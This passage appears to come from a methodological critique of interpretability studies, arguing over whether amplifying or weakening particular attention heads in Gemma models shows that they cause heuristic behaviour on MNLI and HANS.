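If weakening the heads changed nothing, or lowered acceptance of right and wrong options alike, that would count against the claim. Lee, Liu and colleagues argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) that claims about a model's internal workings should be refutable in this way. They warn that interventions often change several behaviours at once, and that different internal features can seem to cause the same behaviour. For example, if a neuron responds to male doctors and every doctor in the data is male, nobody can tell whether it responds to the profession or the gender.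 Similarly, a head that is active for entailed pairs in MNLI could respond to entailment or to overlap, and only items that separate the two can show which.

Kumon and Yanaka's result cannot replace such an experiment. They used Gemma 3 1B, a different and much smaller model than Gemma-2-9B. The heads they amplified help a model work out who did what, so the gain suggests that Gemma 3 makes too little use of sentence structure, whereas Sarkar and Saha claim that similar structure misleads Gemma 2. Kumon and Yanaka also ran each experiment only once, and on HANS they did not compare the chosen heads with random ones.

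They report a single accuracy for all of HANS, so the gain could hide a loss on the entailed items. The gain could also come from a single template, since 2.6 points on the full set of 30,000 items is 780 items, and each of the 30 templates has 1,000.
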